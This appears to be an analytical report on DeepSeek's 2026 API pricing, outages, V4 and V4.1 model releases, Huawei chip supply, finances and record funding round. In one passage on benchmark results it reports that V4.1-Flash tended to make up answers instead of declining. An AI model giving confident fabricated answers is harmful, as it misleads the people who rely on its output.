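Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026) called the price increase a break from the long price war among Chinese developers. DeepSeek had started that war in 2024. It could raise prices because some competitors charged far more. A million output tokens cost $3.96 on V4-Pro at peak, compared with $15 on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $25 on Claude Opus 5, according to 张 in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*.

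### Cheaper again in September

Less than four weeks later, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash at lower prices. TechNode (2026) gives the off-peak rates as 0.02 yuan for cached input, 1 yuan for new input and 4 yuan for output, with double those rates at peak. The example job cost 2 yuan off-peak and 4 yuan at peak, less than a quarter of its August price on V4-Pro. The reason is clearer this time, as V4.1-Flash has a much smaller cache, which DeepSeek said let it "serve more users at a lower cost". The more efficient model let existing chips do more work, which eased the shortage without new deliveries from Huawei.

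Even so, customers who had been using V4-Flash were paying more than in July, when the job cost 1.6 yuan at any hour. DeepSeek had passed on some of the saving and kept part of the August increase.

DeepSeek also dropped its plan to send all V4-Pro requests to the new model from 14 September. Yotta Labs, which sells access to open models, reports in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) that V4-Pro stayed on sale at its August prices. Customers who needed V4-Pro's broader knowledge kept paying more than four times the new model's price.

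The new prices hurt DeepSeek's competitors. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* reports that shares in MiniMax, Z.ai and Alibaba fell steeply in Hong Kong. But DeepSeek did not stay the cheapest for long. On 22 September, OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million tokens of new input, $0.01 for cached input and $0.50 for output. At those prices the example job costs 30 cents, the same as V4.1-Flash's off-peak dollar price and half its peak price. Luna is cheaper for most other jobs, though DeepSeek is cheaper for those that reread more than this one.

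### The October outage

On 15 October, DeepSeek's chatbot and its API for V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash failed at 08:11 Beijing time and came back at 13:04. ABC Color's *La IA china DeepSeek restablece sus servicios tras una caída* (2026) reports three partial outages in the preceding six weeks and nine other periods of poor performance since the start of September. DeepSeek didn't give a cause.

Some experts blamed the outage on a lack of computing power, according to Bloomberg, which also linked the growing number of disruptions to demand for DeepSeek's cheap models. The repeated slowdowns since September are better evidence of a shortage than any single outage, because software faults can stop a service that has plenty of chips. This outage covered the whole of that morning's peak period but began almost an hour before it. DeepSeek had an even longer failure in March, before V4 existed. Mint's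 *DeepSeek outage* describes more than seven hours of trouble that began on a Sunday evening and continued overnight, when demand in China is normally low.

### From research to agents

Liang's reluctance to build products didn't last. Mint reports that by March 2026 DeepSeek was hiring for 17 kinds of agent-related job, including researchers, evaluators and infrastructure engineers. At the launch of V4, DeepSeek (2026) advertised that the model worked with Claude Code, OpenClaw and OpenCode, three popular programs for running agents. On 8 May, while the first round was under negotiation, The Information reported that DeepSeek was planning ways to increase revenue.

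Agents suit a company that charges by the token. A chatbot question uses perhaps a few thousand tokens, while the agent in the example uses 11.2 million on one job. That heavier use also puts far more strain on DeepSeek's chips.

Lin wrote in April that DeepSeek meant to supply the underlying models and stay out of applications. Within months it was offering an application, DeepSeek Harness, an open-source program for running agents that users can extend with plugins. According to Sacra, the number of people connecting to DeepSeek's servers through Harness each day rose from about 271,000 at the end of September to 1.54 million on 4 November. DeepSeek also reported about 35,000 plugins and daily use of about 92 trillion tokens. It plans to create a marketplace for the plugins and support their developers.

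Harness is free, so it makes money only when its users pay for tokens. If those 1.54 million people account for all 92 trillion tokens, each uses an average of about 60 million a day. With the example's mix of tokens and V4.1-Flash's off-peak prices, that would bring in about 10.7 yuan ($1.60) per person per day, or almost $900 million a year in total. The real amount could be much lower, because long-running agents reread even more than the one in the example and DeepSeek plans to give some developers free tokens.

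DeepSeek is looking for larger customers too. Its September announcement invited anyone planning to run V4.1-Flash on 2,000 GPUs to get in touch.

### Why heavy use brought in little money

OpenRouter is a marketplace that routes developers' requests to models from many companies. According to Sacra, weekly use of DeepSeek's models there rose from 0.31 trillion tokens in early January to 10.5 trillion in the last week of July, and to 17.3 trillion a week later.

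This usage was worth very little money. At July's prices, and with the same mix of tokens as in the example, the week's 10.5 trillion tokens would have cost about 1.5 million yuan on V4-Flash or 4.2 million yuan (about $620,000) on V4-Pro, even though developers used 34 times as many tokens that week as in January.

DeepSeek doesn't receive all of that money either, because its weights are open and other companies can sell access to its models. Yotta Labs, for example, sells V4-Pro at $0.99 per million tokens of input and $2.97 per million of output at any hour. DeepSeek charged $1.32 and $3.96 at peak and half as much off-peak, so a company that used the model mostly during Beijing's business hours and had little cached input could save up to a quarter by switching to Yotta Labs. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, includes V4 in its coding subscription alongside its own model. Some Western companies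 use DeepSeek's models through other hosts because they don't want to send DeepSeek their data. This competition limits how far DeepSeek can raise its prices, although a rival host needs enough chips of its own.

Sacra describes the chatbot as free, with no advertisements or purchases, so it brings in no direct revenue. It still runs on the same scarce chips as the API.

The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* puts revenue for the first seven months of 2026 at about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million), roughly ten times the figure for all of 2025. The net loss was about 715 million yuan, compared with 935 million in all of 2025. These numbers come from unnamed people who know the company's finances, and DeepSeek didn't comment on them. The average monthly loss grew from about 78 million yuan to 102 million. 张 writes that the loss had narrowed,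 but this compares seven months with twelve.

The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven-month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan, report says* also reports the company's gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. The margin was 82.9% on the API and 44.6% overall. The API figure was close to the margin of about 84% implied by a theoretical calculation DeepSeek published in March 2025, which assumed every user paid full price.

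The difference between the two margins gives a rough estimate of the cost of free use. If nearly all of the revenue came from the API, serving paying customers cost about 81 million yuan, out of total direct costs of about 263 million. The other 180 million or so probably went mostly to the free chatbot, which would mean DeepSeek spent more than twice as much on free users as on paying ones.

The API margin also supports the view that V4-Pro's launch price was a way to ration computing power. Revenue was growing so fast that much of the seven months' total came from June and July, after the price cut, yet DeepSeek was still keeping more than 80% of what API customers paid.

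In the same seven months, DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on renting servers and buying chips and other equipment, compared with about 1.2 billion in all of 2025, according to 张. That was 23 times its revenue, and despite the high margin on each token, its gross profit of roughly 212 million yuan would have covered less than 2% of it. Most of the 11 billion must have gone on equipment or advance payments, because the net loss would otherwise have been far larger. Companies record such spending as assets and write it off over several years.

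Revenue then grew quickly. Sacra estimates that annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) was $450 million in July, $500 million in August and $1 billion in September. September was the first full month after the August price increase, but V4.1-Flash's lower prices applied for most of it, so higher use must also have contributed. At September's rate, DeepSeek would earn about 6.7 billion yuan in a year, less than it had spent on infrastructure in seven months, so it still needed money from investors to expand.

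### Two suppliers, two kinds of shortage

In September, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* summarizes the report. DeepSeek intends to use the chips to run its models and has no current plans to train on them, even though Huawei designed the 950DT for both. The chips are part of a larger expansion in the region that would draw about a gigawatt of power. Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* notes that neither company has confirmed the plan.

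The order would cost about $3.2 billion if each chip costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes. That is more than two-fifths of what DeepSeek raised in its first round. The order would provide as much inference capacity as about 53,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, based on Cunningham's estimate of the chip's serving speed.

Huawei may take more than a year to deliver DeepSeek's order. Shortages of parts such as advanced memory could limit its output of 950DTs in 2026 to the low hundreds of thousands. Huawei also has other customers in China and wants to supply small numbers abroad. If it made 300,000, DeepSeek's order would take up more than half of them. In April, DeepSeek expected Ascend 950 supernodes to be plentiful in the second half of the year. That was too optimistic, at least for the 950DT, the version that is best at writing answers.

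DeepSeek also raised about twice the 50 billion yuan it had been seeking in the summer for its second round, which closed in the autumn. One reason, reportedly, was that servers with Nvidia's banned B300 chips had become more expensive on the black market. The report doesn't prove that DeepSeek bought any, but the higher price would affect its budget only if it wanted to buy them.

The two reports suggest that DeepSeek still depends on Nvidia for training and increasingly on Huawei for serving its users. Extra money is more useful for getting Nvidia's chips, because smugglers will sell to whoever pays enough, but that supply is illegal and could stop at any time. DeepSeek can buy Huawei's chips legally and with Beijing's encouragement, but only as many as Huawei can make. A delay at Huawei would mean more rationing for customers, and a further rise in the price of B300s would make DeepSeek's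 next large model more expensive to train.

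## The V4.1 release planned for June and what came instead

In early May, while DeepSeek was negotiating its first funding round, reports circulated that it would release V4.1, an improved version of V4, in June. Instead, DeepSeek finished the two V4 models in July and August, then released V4.1-Flash in September. It had still not released a larger V4.1-Pro at the start of December.

### What the May report said

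The June date comes from an article that The Information published on 8 May, *DeepSeek To Raise More than $7 Billion as Startup Plots Revenue Efforts*. The article is paywalled, and its free opening doesn't mention V4.1. The opening covers the funding, including Liang's plan to contribute the most money himself, and attributes this to two people with direct knowledge of the talks.

The details about V4.1 come from websites that retold the article. A day after it appeared, Meng Chen (2026) gave the June date on the Chinese technology site QbitAI, in *DeepSeek Raises Record-Breaking $70 Billion in First Round, V4.1 Scheduled for June*. DataFunTalk's *DeepSeek Raises Record ¥50 B in First Round* also gives June. In English, both pieces make the funding round ten times too large, Meng Chen's in the title and DataFunTalk's in the text.

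OpenClawEco lists the planned features as more tools for businesses, image and audio processing, and better support for MCP, a standard way of connecting models to outside programs and data. It also says the fundraising was speeding up DeepSeek's releases. CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, also mentions business tools and support for more than text. All four sites rely on the same article, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the date. The details about MCP and audio are the least certain.

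### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) has no entry between 24 April and 31 July. In early June, the company's price list still included only V4-Pro and V4-Flash. Its first outside funding round closed in the middle of that month. On 29 June, DeepSeek scheduled the final version of V4 for mid-July, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing* (2026). It missed that date too, releasing V4-Flash about two weeks late and V4-Pro about four weeks late.

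| Date | Release | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | V4-Flash, final version | Same size and architecture, new post-training |
| 13 August | V4-Pro, final version | Better at agent tasks |
| 21 August | V4-Flash-Vision-Exp | Experimental image input |
| 10 September | V4.1-Flash | New architecture, with image input built in |
| 17 October | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Same architecture, new weights |

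The change log gives no reason for the delays. Qu writes in *China’s DeepSeek Launches Long-Awaited AI Model* that DeepSeek had also repeatedly postponed a major update before V4, while Moonshot, MiniMax and other Chinese rivals kept releasing theirs.

It is also unclear whether the V4.1 described in the May report was the model that came out in September. A new number after the decimal point often means further training of an existing model, which is what DeepSeek did for the final V4-Flash in July. But V4.1-Flash was a new design that needed its own pre-training. The reported features arrived piecemeal. The July and August versions worked with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and image input followed in August and September. In November DeepSeek began selling speech recognition and speech synthesis as separate services. MCP does not appear in the change log up to then.

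V4.1-Pro seemed close in early November. 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) ("The long-awaited big one has finally appeared") reported that DeepSeek had quietly begun testing it on users who requested V4-Pro. The main evidence came from a developer of LobeHub, a program for running agents. Of the developer's 50 private test tasks, the August version of V4-Pro passed 24, and the model that answered in November passed 32.

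To pass a task, a model had to complete it three times in a row, which makes a small improvement look large. If all the tasks were equally hard, raising the success rate per attempt from 78% to 86% would raise the pass rate from about 47% to about 64%, which is roughly this result. The two versions scored about the same when one success was enough. The model may well have changed, but the test can't show that the change was to V4.1-Pro.

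快科技 reported rumours of a release within the following week. DeepSeek's next change log entry, on 13 November, was about search and file tools. On 1 December, the company said the model serving its users on Huawei's chips was V4.1-Flash, not a Pro model.

### How V4.1-Flash differs from V4

V4.1-Flash is larger than its name suggests. Its main network has 552 billion parameters, almost twice as many as V4-Flash and about a third as many as V4-Pro. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the company's release note, calls it the smallest model of a new family.

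The biggest change is in how it processes input. In V4, every input token passes through every layer, because each layer makes its own cache entries from the output of the layer below. If input tokens skipped the upper layers, those layers would have no cache entries for those tokens when the model began generating output.

V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, 20 in an encoder and 20 in a decoder. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, vLLM's guide to running the model, explains that the decoder's long-range cache comes directly from the encoder's final output. An input token can therefore stop after layer 20, while an output token must pass through all 40. This is why the model uses 8 billion parameters per input token and 16 billion per output token.

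DeepSeek calls the encoder causal because each token in it uses only earlier tokens. In the classic encoder-decoder models built for translation, every input token could draw on the whole input, so adding a sentence would change all the stored results. In V4.1-Flash, the stored results for old text stay valid when new text is added, so an agent can keep reusing them.

The saving depends on the job. The agent in the pricing example reads 1 million new tokens and writes 200,000. Multiplying tokens by active parameters gives a rough measure of the work:

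V4-Pro: 49 × 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 58.8

V4-Flash: 13 × 1 + 13 × 0.2 = 15.6

V4.1-Flash: 8 × 1 + 16 × 0.2 = 11.2

By this count, which leaves out attention, V4.1-Flash does less than a fifth as much work as V4-Pro and 28% less than V4-Flash. It does more work than V4-Flash only if the output is more than about 1.7 times as long as the new input. That could happen with a short question that takes a lot of reasoning, since reasoning counts as output.

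#### A smaller cache with less merging

DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash's cache needs a quarter of the fast memory and an eighth of the disk space of the previous generation's. In V4, nearly every layer keeps its own list of cache entries, each of which merges 4 or 128 tokens. In V4.1-Flash, only four layers make such lists and the others read them, but each entry covers only one or two tokens.

Counting the cache entries shows that the quarter is plausible. V4-Flash has 21 layers that store an entry for every four tokens and 20 that store one for every 128, which comes to about 5.4 entries per token. V4.1-Flash stores between two and four. Its entries use 4-bit numbers, while V4's mostly used 8-bit ones, so each takes roughly half the space. If the entries contain the same number of values, the new cache should be between 18% and 37% of the size of the old one. At 890 bytes per token, the lawyer's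 file takes about 89 megabytes, compared with about 500 in V4-Pro.

The extra saving on disk probably comes from the sliding windows of recent tokens, which took up nearly half of V4's stored cache. vLLM's guide describes a "replay" step for the decoder's windows when a request reuses saved text, which suggests the model now recomputes them instead of loading them from storage. Dropping half of the stored data and shrinking the rest to a quarter would leave an eighth.

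The weak point of V4's design is that it loses detail in long texts, and less merging should preserve more of it. DeepSeek's change log doesn't include a retrieval score to confirm this.

#### Phrase tables, images and guessing ahead

V4.1-Flash also has what DeepSeek calls Engram memory. Two of its layers take the last two, three and four tokens and look up each combination in a table with about 384 million rows of 256 numbers. A learned gate then controls how much of the result is added to the layer's input. This lets the model retrieve stored information about common phrases with almost no calculation.

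The two tables hold another 196.6 billion parameters, which brings the total to almost 750 billion, more than V3 had. But a server can keep the tables in its ordinary memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful than the memory on AI chips. That leaves about 315 of the model's roughly 511 gigabytes to fit on the chips, compared with roughly 850 for V4-Pro.

A separate 32-layer network converts each image into at most 1,024 tokens, which then pass through the same layers as text. The router applies a different adjustment to image tokens when it chooses experts, so that image and text tokens don't compete for the same ones.

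A small add-on network speeds up generation by guessing the next five tokens, which the main model checks in one pass. In its speed tests, vLLM assumes that each pass yields about 3.5 tokens. Getting several tokens per pass helps a good deal because memory speed is the main limit during decode.

On 1 December, DeepSeek published the model's speeds on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, along with the software it uses on the chip. IT之家's *国产算力换挡提速* ("Domestic computing power shifts up a gear") gives the figures from live service. Requests averaged 98,000 tokens of input, half of them got their first token within 277 milliseconds, and a single user's answer arrived at 138 tokens per second. DeepSeek put the revenue at 118 yuan per chip per hour at off-peak prices. If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it would earn back its price in about 48 days of constant use, before the cost of servers, power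 and staff. Chips are idle some of the time, but the figure helps explain why DeepSeek wanted 160,000 of them.

### How good it is

These are DeepSeek's own scores, in percent. A dash means that the change log has no score for that version.

| Test | V4-Flash, July | V4-Pro, August | V4.1-Flash, September | V4.1-Flash, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | – | 42.7 | 39.1 | 44.0 |
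| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | – | 60.0 | 63.9 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.7 | 87.9 | 90.6 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | – | 31.2 | 42.3 |
| NL2Repo (building a software project from a description) | 54.2 | 61.5 | 65.4 | 68.2 |
| CyberGym (finding security flaws) | 76.7 | 83.3 | 88.1 | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | 25.2 | 25.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

V4-Pro can't read images, so the first row uses V4.1-Flash's scores on the text questions alone. With image questions included, V4.1-Flash scored 36.8 in September and 42.6 in October.

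V4.1-Flash beat V4-Pro on the agent tests from the start. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, where a model has to rely on what it knows, it trailed V4-Pro by 3.6 points in September and overtook it only with the October update. The September scores come from V4.1-Flash's highest reasoning setting, but according to vLLM's guide, DeepSeek found that settings of 60 to 80 on a scale of 100 keep most of the accuracy while using well under half the tokens.

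DeepSeek also compared the October version with American models. Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance* lists its score on the programming test DeepSWE as 77, against 74 for Claude Opus 5 and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its cost as about $0.20 per coding task.

Independent results were less flattering. At the September launch, Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that early outside tests suggested good performance for the price rather than a clear lead in intelligence. Artificial Analysis gave the October version a score of 45 on its Intelligence Index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*. That was second among large open models, but 13 points below Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than the ones in DeepSeek's comparison. V4-Pro's August version scored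 23 in November. If both scores come from the same version of the index, as their dates suggest, the October version is far ahead of V4-Pro.

Like V4, the October version tended to make up an answer when it should have declined to give one. It answered 43% of the questions correctly on Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, one of the best results for an open model, but ranked among the worst at recognizing which questions it couldn't answer.

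### The attempt to retire V4-Pro

On 9 September, the day before V4.1-Flash came out, DeepSeek announced that it planned to redirect V4-Pro requests to the new model and charge the new model's price. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek：将于明日发布 V4.1 Flash 模型，各项指标全面超越 V4 Pro*, quotes the notice, in which DeepSeek described this as the responsible thing to do for users. V4.1-Flash had outperformed V4-Pro on performance, cost, speed and total time in tests inside and outside the company.

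DeepSeek almost immediately postponed the switch to noon on 14 September, Beijing time, in a message posted by lionkor (2026) in *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*. In it, DeepSeek repeated that the new model had "comprehensively surpassed V4 Pro across all key metrics". DeepSeek then gave up the switch "in response to user demand", according to its change log.

The change log doesn't specify what those users wanted. One plausible reason is knowledge, since DeepSeek's own score on Humanity's Last Exam without tools contradicted its claim about "all key metrics" in September, and V4-Pro's preview had answered far more short factual questions than V4-Flash's. Another is that a business that has tested its software with one model can't safely switch to another in five days, even a better one.

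Moving a job from V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash would have freed most of the computing power the job used at a time when chips were short, a benefit DeepSeek didn't mention. But DeepSeek would also have given up more than three-quarters of the revenue from a job like the one in the pricing example.

V4-Pro was on top only briefly. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that after the July update, the smaller V4-Flash overtook V4-Pro's preview on independent tests. DeepSeek released the final version of V4-Pro two weeks later, and four weeks after that it wanted to retire the model. For agent work, which DeepSeek was counting on for revenue, a better design and more post-training evidently mattered more than V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters.

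DeepSeek still plans a V4.1-Pro and says the new architecture is meant for larger sizes, so it hasn't given up on large models. It also couldn't have withdrawn V4-Pro completely, because the weights are public.

### What investors could rely on in June

Investors had said that DeepSeek's valuation would depend on how well its latest models performed, according to the Wall Street Journal reporting that Qu cites. When the first round closed, those models were the April previews of V4. Investors could download them, read about how they worked and consult the tests by Artificial Analysis and CAISI. They had only a reported release date and a list of features for V4.1, unless DeepSeek showed them an unreleased version.

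They may not have learned much more from the company. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, a November report on the second round, describes investors who received limited information and had almost no room to negotiate. If DeepSeek told them as little in June, they had to judge its plans mostly from its past work.

The first-round investors committed their money before the planned June release date. V4's delays were a reason to doubt that date, but nobody could know that V4.1 would arrive in September or that it would make V4-Pro look expensive. Investors in the second round, which closed in the autumn, could try V4.1-Flash before committing.

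## What V4 had to do with investors' interest

DeepSeek's reported valuation doubled in the week before V4 came out and more than doubled again in the two weeks after. The release came too late to explain the first rise but probably contributed to the second. By early May, however, the fundraising had also changed from a small sale of shares into the largest first round a Chinese start-up had ever raised.

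### The valuation before and after the release

| Date in 2026 | News | Valuation | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | DeepSeek is in talks with outside investors | at least $10 billion | at least $300 million |
| 22 April | Tencent and Alibaba are in the talks | more than $20 billion | – |
| **24 April** | **DeepSeek releases the V4 preview** | – | – |
| 6 May | The Big Fund, a state chip fund, is in talks to lead | about $45 billion | – |
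| 8 May | DeepSeek wants a much larger round | – | up to 50 billion yuan ($7.35 billion) |
| 15–16 June | The round has closed | more than $50 billion | more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) |

The first row comes from Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Seeks to Raise Money at $10B-Plus Valuation* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Five days later, The Information wrote that DeepSeek had raised its price because its first talks with investors had attracted so much interest. The $45 billion figure comes from the Financial Times' *DeepSeek nears $45bn valuation as China’s ‘Big Fund’ leads investment talks*.

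These are publication dates, and the people in the talks may have known each figure some days earlier. That doesn't change the order of events before the release, because the $20 billion figure was public two days before V4.

Of the $35 billion increase up to 6 May, $25 billion came after V4's release. The proportional increases before and after the release were about the same, though, with a doubling before it and a factor of 2.25 after it.

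Reports of DeepSeek's final valuation differ. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) cites a Reuters range of $52 billion to $59 billion. A source in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) put the post-money valuation at about 400 billion yuan ($59.2 billion). A Chinese article translated by Sinocism (2026) gives 367.5 billion yuan before the new money. The post-money figure of 350.88 billion yuan ($51.82 billion) is probably the most reliable, because Sacra takes it from a regulatory filing in July. If it is right, the valuation rose only about 15% after 6 May.

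### What investors already expected

Investors could form a view of V4 before its release. On 20 April, Zhang (2026), in *Chinese AI star DeepSeek eyes $10 billion valuation*, wrote that DeepSeek was likely to release V4 by the end of the month and that it would have more than a trillion parameters. Investors negotiating that week had reason to expect a very large model soon, so some of the $20 billion may already have reflected their expectations for V4.

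Before V4's release, investors couldn't know how good it would be or be sure that it would come out. According to EqualOcean, there had been rumours that a lack of computing power and the loss of researchers had delayed it indefinitely. By ending those rumours, the release would have justified a higher price even if the model had surprised nobody.

But this can't easily explain the rise from $20 billion to $45 billion. Suppose investors thought DeepSeek was worth $45 billion with a strong V4 and $10 billion without one. A price of $20 billion would then imply that they saw only a 29% chance of a strong V4, since 0.29 × 45 + 0.71 × 10 is about 20. That seems too pessimistic about the lab that had made R1, days before a release the press was already announcing. V4 was also roughly what one would have expected from a leading Chinese lab. It ranked third among open models within a week and was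 some months behind the American frontier.

More likely, DeepSeek had set the $20 billion price for a small round with another purpose, and investors could never have bought as much as they wanted at that price.

### Why DeepSeek was selling shares

The Financial Times' *DeepSeek targets $20bn valuation to stop poaching of staff*, published just before V4, explains that purpose. Two people with knowledge of the talks said that DeepSeek had no urgent need for capital and expected to raise only a few hundred million dollars. It wanted a valuation because AI researchers receive much of their pay as stock options, which are hard to compare with a rival's offer when the company has no valuation. DeepSeek had lost Guo Daya, a leading author of the R1 paper, to ByteDance, and Wang Bingxuan, who had worked on training its models, to Tencent. If the talks failed, Liang was considering a share buyback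 or a valuation formula based on the company's performance, neither of which would have raised money.

From the start, The Information's sources gave a different reason. *China's DeepSeek is Raising Money for First Time, At $10 Billion-Plus Valuation* (Liu, Yang and Osawa) cites five people who said DeepSeek wanted more money to compete in an expensive race. In June, three people familiar with Liang's thinking told The Information that Anthropic's April preview of Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, had changed his mind. Liang concluded that matching such a model would take far more data and computing power, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek's $7.4bn raise is one symptom of China's AI cash surge* (2026).

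The two explanations fit different stages of the round. DeepSeek first asked for $300 million, which would have covered less than six weeks of its average spending on servers and chips in the first seven months of 2026. Raising that amount makes more sense as a way to price stock options than as preparation for a race with Anthropic. By May, DeepSeek wanted 50 billion yuan, which makes sense only as funding for computing power.

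The higher valuation also made the larger round possible. Raising $7.35 billion at a pre-money valuation of $10 billion would have meant giving up 42% of the company, compared with 14% at $45 billion. In May, a person considering an investment told the Financial Times that Liang might raise more for computing now that the valuation had gone up. On this account, V4 may have helped enlarge the round by raising the valuation, though it wasn't why Liang started looking for money.

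Fortune (2026) argued in July that DeepSeek still didn't really need outside investors, because High-Flyer could pay for years of research. Liang had 20 billion yuan to put into the round himself, but at the rate of spending in the first seven months, that would have covered infrastructure for only about 13 months.

### What investors said they wanted

Few investors have explained their interest in DeepSeek. Most of those Liu approached after the round didn't want to talk about it (*DeepSeek Financing Story*, 2026), and the few existing statements are anonymous.

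The would-be investor who spoke to the Financial Times came closest to crediting V4 for investors' interest. This person rated DeepSeek's coding ability among the best in China and noted that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and Moonshot, which are also strong at coding, expected their revenue to keep surging. The argument was about income from coding agents, which depends on V4 being good at code, as DeepSeek's release had just advertised. It did not rest on cheap million-token inputs or Huawei's chips.

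Two of the participating investors spoke to Liu in much less commercial terms. One treasured every document from the deal and hoped to frame them. The other recited a 16-character maxim from V4's release announcement about keeping to one's own path despite praise or slander. V4 made an impression on that investor, but more through the announcement's attitude than the model. A third worried that everyone agreed on DeepSeek too readily, since investments that everybody wants tend to end badly.

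The questions investors asked Liang in a four-hour online meeting in mid-May may better show what they cared about. A transcript leaked in July, and neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. According to ChinaTalk, training on Chinese chips drew more questions than any other topic. That suggests DeepSeek's work with Huawei mattered to investors, but ChinaTalk reads the questions as a sign that Liang had trouble convincing them. He reportedly said that DeepSeek bought Huawei's chips mainly to support Chinese hardware, and that bigger internet companies needed them more because DeepSeek could get "some noncompliant chips". That answer would not have reassured an investor who hoped DeepSeek no longer depended on Nvidia.

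The Low Down, a newsletter by the consultancy Momentum Works, translated 13 of the exchanges. Seven are about research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), such as how a model might keep learning after its training ends. Others deal with spending, products and the stock market. One investor asked about Liang's claim that Chinese models were more efficient than American ones, and where else they might be stronger. None of the 13 questions mentions V4. The newsletter chose them, so they aren't a representative sample, but they suggest that the investors, who had been able to use V4 for three weeks, were more curious about what DeepSeek would do next than about V4.

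The other reported motives are inferences. The Financial Times' reporters wrote that the Big Fund's backing would promote a Chinese ecosystem of models, software and chips, which explains a state fund's interest better than a private investor's. The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* likewise concluded in May that the deal's "strategic logic has changed substantially", although the Big Fund didn't lead the round in the end. The Information linked the battery maker CATL's interest to its growing business selling power equipment to AI data centres. DeepSeek would be a useful customer for that business whichever model it was running.

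### What similar companies cost

Even an investor who had never tried V4 could have thought DeepSeek was cheap at $20 billion compared with its competitors. The table gives valuations in billions of dollars from the two Financial Times articles and Jiang, except for DeepSeek's June figure, which comes from the July filing. The figures for MiniMax and Zhipu are market values because both companies are listed in Hong Kong.

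| Company | Just before V4 | 6 May | Mid-June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 18 | – | 30 |
| MiniMax | 34 | – | 17.7 |
| Zhipu | 58 | 52 | 95 |
| DeepSeek | more than 20 | about 45 | about 52 |

DeepSeek used Moonshot as a partial benchmark for its own valuation, according to Sing Tao Headline's *DeepSeek︱估值上调至200亿美元 市传腾讯、阿里洽谈首轮外部融资* (2026) ("Valuation raised to $20 billion as Tencent and Alibaba reportedly discuss first outside round"). Some analysts who compared DeepSeek with Zhipu and MiniMax already thought it might be worth more. Its $20 billion valuation was about a third of Zhipu's, though Zhipu was far less famous.

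The comparison had a weakness. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Seeks $20 Billion Valuation as Tech Giants Weigh Investment* (2026) notes that DeepSeek, unlike the two listed companies, had little revenue, and that its preference for open technology over profit had started a debate about how to value it. But MiniMax and Zhipu had each gone public in January at a valuation of less than $10 billion, and three months later the market valued one at more than three times as much and the other at more than five times as much. Investors who had missed those gains had a strong reason to want shares in DeepSeek before it listed.

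A general rise in AI valuations doesn't by itself explain the jump in DeepSeek's value after V4. Zhipu's value fell by about 10% between the two Financial Times articles, while DeepSeek's more than doubled, and MiniMax lost almost half of its value by mid-June. Moonshot is the closest comparison, since it was also private and had a strong new open model. Its value rose by two-thirds between April and June. If DeepSeek had risen from $20 billion at the same rate, it would have been worth about $33 billion in June. V4 could plausibly account for at most the remaining $19 billion or so, and part of that came from the Big Fund's interest and a starting price that was probably too low.

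### A chance that had never come up before

Liu writes that even the most competitive investors hadn't expected DeepSeek ever to accept outside investment, and that many firms that heard about the round didn't try to join because they assumed they had no chance. Four days before V4 came out, Zhang had described places in the round as extremely scarce. Most of the eventual investors first met Liang at the May meeting, after DeepSeek had largely decided who could invest.

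DeepSeek was in a strong enough position to set conditions for investors. It reportedly kept a list of acceptable funds, accepted only yuan and at first required each investor to put in at least 5 billion yuan ($740 million). Very few Chinese venture funds can put even 3 billion yuan into one deal, so it lowered the minimum to 1.5 billion yuan. Hillhouse and Sequoia China, two of the country's best-known investment firms, weren't on the final list. People close to Sequoia mentioned concerns about its overseas backers.

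Liu counted about 100 organizations and individuals who had put money into the funds of the ten or so institutions that were able to invest in DeepSeek. They included a bottled-water company, a distillery and a maker of traditional medicine. Few of them seem likely to have compared V4's test scores with Kimi's, and they relied instead on a fund manager who had secured a place.

Scarcity best explains the doubling before V4. DeepSeek had published no new flagship model that week and had hardly any revenue, but Liang had become willing to sell.

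### What Liang offered in return

Liang contributed 20 billion yuan, about 40% of the round. Sinocism's translation lists 10 billion from Tencent, 5 billion from CATL, and 3 billion each from the internet companies NetEase and JD.com and the venture firm IDG Capital. It doesn't list Alibaba, which had been in the talks in April.

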